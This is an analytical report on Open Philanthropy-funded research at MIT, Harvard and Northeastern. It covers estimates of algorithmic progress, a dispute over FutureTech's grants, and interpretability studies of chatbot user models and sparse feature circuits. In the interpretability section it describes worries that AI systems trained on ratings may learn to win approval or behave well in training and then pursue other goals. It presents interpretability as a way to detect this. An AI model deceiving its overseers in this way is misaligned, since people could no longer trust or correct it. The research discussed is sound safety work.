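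The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. If the same curves continue up to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, reduced it by another factor of 3.7.

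With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed about every 11 months. After two years, a bit less than a quarter of the original compute would be needed, about twice as much as the eight-month estimate implies. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the gain depends on scale. For very small models, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law.

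The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might also have made the LSTMs scale well, since few people have studied how to scale them. When they made the gap between the two curves 25% larger or smaller, most of the gain still depended on scale. I therefore trust the direction of the result much more than the exact factor.

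They also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network at a time, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against that baseline there is no growth. A forecaster who used an old method as the baseline could therefore measure rapid progress while nobody was improving on current methods.

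### What later work did to the estimate

In February 2026 the group published *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson), which compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of compute from improvements shared across the field and from each company's own techniques. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or by half about every seven months, which is close to the 2024 estimate.

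However, nearly all of that gain had appeared by the middle of the period, and the estimate for the final nine months is no higher. Among major developers alone, the gain was only about twofold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain. I therefore doubt that the agreement with the eight-month figure is more than luck. The paper's funding declaration reads "Not applicable", so there is no basis for saying that Open Philanthropy funded it.

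Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which fits the finding that large developers gain most. Their results for small models seem to contradict that finding. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, far more than one would expect if better methods help small models little.

But the studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at network design and next-word prediction up to 2023, whereas the test scores also reflect better data, fine-tuning and learning from a larger model. A small model that learns from a larger one can be cheap to train because someone has already paid to train the larger one.

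Other researchers' estimates vary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the 8.4-month figure among its estimates and notes that the one from retraining old architectures is much lower than the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about sixfold a year for modern models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its data suggest a factor of 60 a year, but its author expects about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

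*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines possible causes of the finding about scale without disputing it. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T, so doubling either doubles capability. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A is larger than T, a better algorithm has no effect until compute increases. But researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that work at small scales, and progress would slow less than the historical pattern suggests.

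This matters for proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in two years. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, it would have to fall to 1/3,600, and monitoring would soon be impractical. If most improvements need scale, small unmonitored developers are less of a worry, and a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The estimates still vary enough to support quite different policies, but the research clearly addresses a question that a funder of AI governance needs answered.

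### The AI Risk Repository

FutureTech also hosts the AI Risk Repository, a free database of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the team that maintains it, says it contains more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers. The team also reports more than 360 citations of its work, including in the International AI Safety Reports, and says the company Credo AI used the database in designing its system of AI controls. Several CBAI fellows have worked with the team, so some of the student funding helped staff research at FutureTech. The initiative does not name a funder in its public description.

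### The dispute over $16.7 million

In July 2024 a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, asked why Open Philanthropy had given Thompson's research $16.7 million, the total of the first three grants. In the post, *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* (2024), the user criticized two papers. The user considered Thompson's most cited work, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), flawed, and thought a 2024 paper modelling the costs of computer vision systems that use deep learning was irrelevant to existential risk. The user also pointed out that Epoch had received only $9.1 million and that people widely read and used its work.

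Peter Slattery, who disclosed past, present and possible future ties to FutureTech, gave the longest defence. Slattery said that these were not "AI safety" grants, that Open Philanthropy had funded neither paper, and that the money was to be spent over several years, so much of the work might not have started or been published yet. The lab's research had also reached policymakers and was cited in the 2024 Economic Report of the President. Slattery expected unpublished projects to be very valuable but could not discuss them, so readers could not check this claim.

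Peter Barnett agreed with the critic that the two papers were flawed and not very useful for reducing existential risk. But Barnett noted that neither paper acknowledged Open Philanthropy's funding, and recommended other work by Thompson, including *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Another commenter, who had once applied for an internship at FutureTech, praised the group's paper *Beyond AI Exposure* because it compared the cost of automating tasks through computer vision with wages. Many earlier studies had just asked people which jobs AI could do. The commenter was still surprised by the size of the grants, since economics research is usually cheap.

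Open Philanthropy files all four grants under potential risks from advanced AI. But it classed over 90% of the 2020 grant as AI governance, so calling the work "AI safety" may wrongly suggest technical safety research.

The missing acknowledgements are a weaker defence than they seem. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the defenders' best example, doesn't acknowledge Open Philanthropy either, so the same test would exclude it. The foundation also probably wanted papers like the two under attack, since estimating the cost of deep learning projects was one of the aims of the 2020 grant, and the 2020 paper is probably the one Muehlhauser had praised. The two sides really disagreed about whether research like this helps to prevent a catastrophe, and checking who paid for it can't settle that.

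Slattery's point about timing was much better. The 2022 and 2023 grants each ran for four years, and the study of algorithms and scale, the clearest example of relevant work with Open Philanthropy's name on it, appeared 16 months after the argument. The joke about 70 years of writing also left out the stated purpose of the largest grant, which was to hire people. At the same rate of about $240,000 per person per year, the money would pay for about 17 people over four years.

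The dispute did not settle whether a lab of that size was worth the money. Someone who thinks better forecasts lead to better AI policy can now cite the group's three papers on what drives AI progress, but only the one on algorithms and scale names Open Philanthropy as a funder. Six months after the dispute, the foundation gave another $3.6 million. It was evidently satisfied, but unlike its critics, it had seen the lab's budget and unpublished work.

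## Interpretability and honesty research at Northeastern, Harvard and MIT, 2022 to 2025

In April 2022, a month after the largest FutureTech grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for work on AI alignment using deep learning. Two of the 24 recipients worked in the Boston area. David Bau of Northeastern received money for interpretability, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT for "truthful and honest AI". Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* doesn't list individual amounts, but an equal split would give each recipient about $600,000. Applicants could normally ask for at most $1 million over two years, so neither is likely to have received much more than that.

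Open Philanthropy raised the round's total to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16,604,737 as of its May 2025 update. By then the list of recipients included Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, who works with Bau.

The foundation explained its reasons for this round much more fully than for FutureTech. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal worried that training powerful systems on human ratings might produce systems that merely look good to the raters. They also worried that a system might behave well throughout training and pursue something else once people rely on it. Interpretability could reveal such problems before they show up in behaviour.

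The call defined a truthful system as one that avoids false statements and an honest one as one that accurately reports what it believes. A system that reports a mistaken belief is therefore honest but not truthful. Honest systems could help human raters by telling them the consequences of an action.

Every grantee had to send a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, so the foundation should know much more about the results than its grant pages show. That matters most for Hadfield-Menell, whose 2022 award is hard to connect to any particular result. Hadfield-Menell describes the MIT group's research broadly, as covering the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback and the social structures needed to oversee AI. The group's later support included $30,000 over three years, dated September 2024 in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic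 Alignment Group*. At $10,000 a year, that would pay for some equipment or travel but not for a researcher.

### Bau's lab and Sam Marks

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023 it supported a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks. It first listed the cost as $116,072 in *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and later as $72,062. The foundation gave no reason for the change, but Marks may have left for Anthropic earlier than planned. In May 2024 it recommended another $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research.

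With the lower figure, the three grants come to $1.73 million, less than a tenth of what FutureTech received from 2022 onwards.

Marks had organised HAIST's introductory fellowship in autumn 2022. Within a year, the foundation that paid for HAIST's office was also paying for Marks's research post, in a lab it already supported. This clearly links the student groups to funded research, but it isn't evidence that the groups turned novices into scientists. Marks received a Harvard doctorate in mathematics in May 2023, for work on p-adic Hodge theory, and so was already a trained researcher when the fellowship began. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, Marks had also spent the summer of 2022 in MATS, a 13-week programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. HAIST may have encouraged Marks's move from mathematics to AI, but MATS came first and explains the move at least as well.

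Two other organisers also became authors of research described below. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* names Eric Michaud as organiser of MAIA's reading group on the science of deep learning, and Oam Patel as organiser of the two groups' research programme. Patel had already written a paper with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard before Open Philanthropy funded their lab. The groups attracted people who could do research, but it is unclear how many would have done it anyway.

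Bau and Marks spoke at an AISST-MAIA workshop in April 2025, according to CAIAC, another student AI safety group that attended.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years for research led by Wattenberg and Viégas. They would study how far language models form an internal picture of the user and of themselves as separate agents, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Of the 13 grants to Harvard that Open Philanthropy lists, totalling about $15.2 million, this is the only one it files under AI risk. Research on bednets and on solar geoengineering each received more than this project.

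The first half of that question is the subject of Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, for example that the user is male:

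p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If a formula this simple predicts the user's gender well, the activations must contain information about gender, though the chatbot may not be using it.

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose characteristics were known. Real ones were not available, so they had language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced 13,900 conversations. They added "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) after the last message and trained the probes on the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait.

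Chen and colleagues tested whether the chatbot used this information by changing it. While the chatbot answered, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers, which shifted its internal representation of the user towards, for example, an older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match each of two answers to the kind of user it was meant for. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions on each trait, compared with 50% for guessing.

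The probes that read a trait most accurately were not the best at changing it. For age, one probe read the trait with 98% accuracy and steered the answers successfully 90% of the time, while another read it with 96% accuracy and steered them successfully every time. A probe's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to what information the chatbot uses.

The changes also had side effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

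Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displays the four traits beside the conversation and lets users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Nearly half of them noticed biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Seven worried about privacy, but participants generally wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average.

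After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have scored about 86%. Averaged over whole conversations, the actual dashboard was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

But a dashboard like this can be useful even when the chatbot is wrong about the user, as long as it correctly shows what the chatbot has inferred. One man saw that the chatbot had classed him as female, which explained why it kept recommending dresses. The steering results and cases like this are better evidence that the dashboard works than its accuracy about users.

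The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy among several funders but don't specify which grant paid for the work. The study appeared five months after the Harvard award, so it may well have begun before it. The study doesn't address the other half of the grant's question, whether language models represent themselves as distinct agents.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) confirmed the main finding in three newer models from different developers but found a problem with the Harvard data. A language model that role-plays a woman tends to choose stereotypically female topics, so the probes may have learned to detect stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead wrote 14,000 conversations from templates, so that they could control what users said about themselves separately from the topics discussed.

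When users had said nothing about themselves, all three models inferred their traits, especially gender and race, from stereotypes. For some groups, this continued even when users had stated the opposite. If a user said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes, a model could still class him as a woman. Steering with a probe's weights moved the models back towards what the user had said. The chatbot's picture of its user therefore seems to be real and adjustable, but it depends more on stereotypes than the Harvard study could show.

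### Tracing a decision through a model

Researchers can only use a probe to look for something they have already thought of. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how a model reaches a decision when researchers have not first guessed what it relies on. Bau, Belinkov and Michaud are also among the paper's six authors.

They looked for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a recognisable pattern, such as a plural noun. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so they are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

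x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the f's are zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is what the autoencoder didn't capture, which was 1% to 15% of the variation.

Their main test was grammar. Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". The researchers ran the model on the first phrase with one feature set to the value it has for the second, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from "is" toward "are". Doing this for every feature would have taken too long, so they estimated most of the effects mathematically. The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

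To measure how much a circuit explains, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value and checked how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, while preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that a single error term can carry a lot of information that nobody can interpret, so the comparison somewhat favors the features. The circuit they examined by hand, with 86 features and error terms, explained only 21% of performance on its type of sentence.

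In a more practical experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely on gender. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and removed them. The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers predict gender no better than chance.

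| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the original, biased biographies, the edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons instead worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

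This is close to the problem in Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. If a rater approves of every good action in training and of nothing else, no one can tell from the training data whether a system learned to do good or to win approval, just as no one could separate profession from gender using the biographies. Someone who can read the system's features might be able to tell. But the researchers designed the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted signal, so judging the features was much easier than it would be if the problem were unknown. Features that promote words about women are also probably easier to recognise than features for seeking approval.

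According to the acknowledgements, an Open Philanthropy alignment grant supported Marks and a joint one supported Bau and Belinkov. The joint grant may have come from the April 2022 round, since the foundation later added Belinkov to its list.

### Are features better than neurons?

Later work has substantially weakened the comparison with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the grammar test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Part of each layer computes a long list of intermediate values and then compresses them into a shorter output. Earlier studies had used the output, and switching to the intermediate values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with features. About 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the model's performance.

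Arora and colleagues used a different model from Marks and colleagues, so the original count of 1,500 neurons may still be right for Pythia-70M. But it no longer supports the general claim that circuits made of features are much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Using neurons also takes less computation, because it requires no autoencoder, and it leaves no unexplained error.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, however, and the experiment with professors and nurses depended on people understanding what they removed. On interpretability, the evidence still favours features. Crowdworkers in the 2024 study rated them easier to interpret than neurons, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports the same result from an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. But random neurons may be harder to interpret than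 the few that matter for a task. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons with a clear role, such as linking a city to its state. Repeating the experiment on biographies with such neurons would show whether features are still worth the extra effort.

Another weakness of features is that there is no single correct list of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that different sets of features can describe the same activations, although it also cites feature circuits as a useful advance. A researcher who trained a second autoencoder might therefore have to judge a different set of features, and might miss something that was obvious in the first.

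Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warned against inferring too much from successful edits, because an edit can change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Removing the gender features shows that they affected the classifier, but confirming the whole circuit would also require testing the connections between features. The same caution applies to steering in the Harvard study. Simple directions like those behind the dashboard may work better than autoencoder features when the only goal is to control the model. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, simple directions scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods were applied at different layers.

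Some of the criticism came from the funded researchers. Bau, Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, who also worked on the feature circuits study, helped create *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, again with money from Open Philanthropy. Its results cast doubt on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders for locating variables that researchers already know a model uses. The results do not show whether sparse autoencoders help to find unknown variables, which was the original reason for using them.
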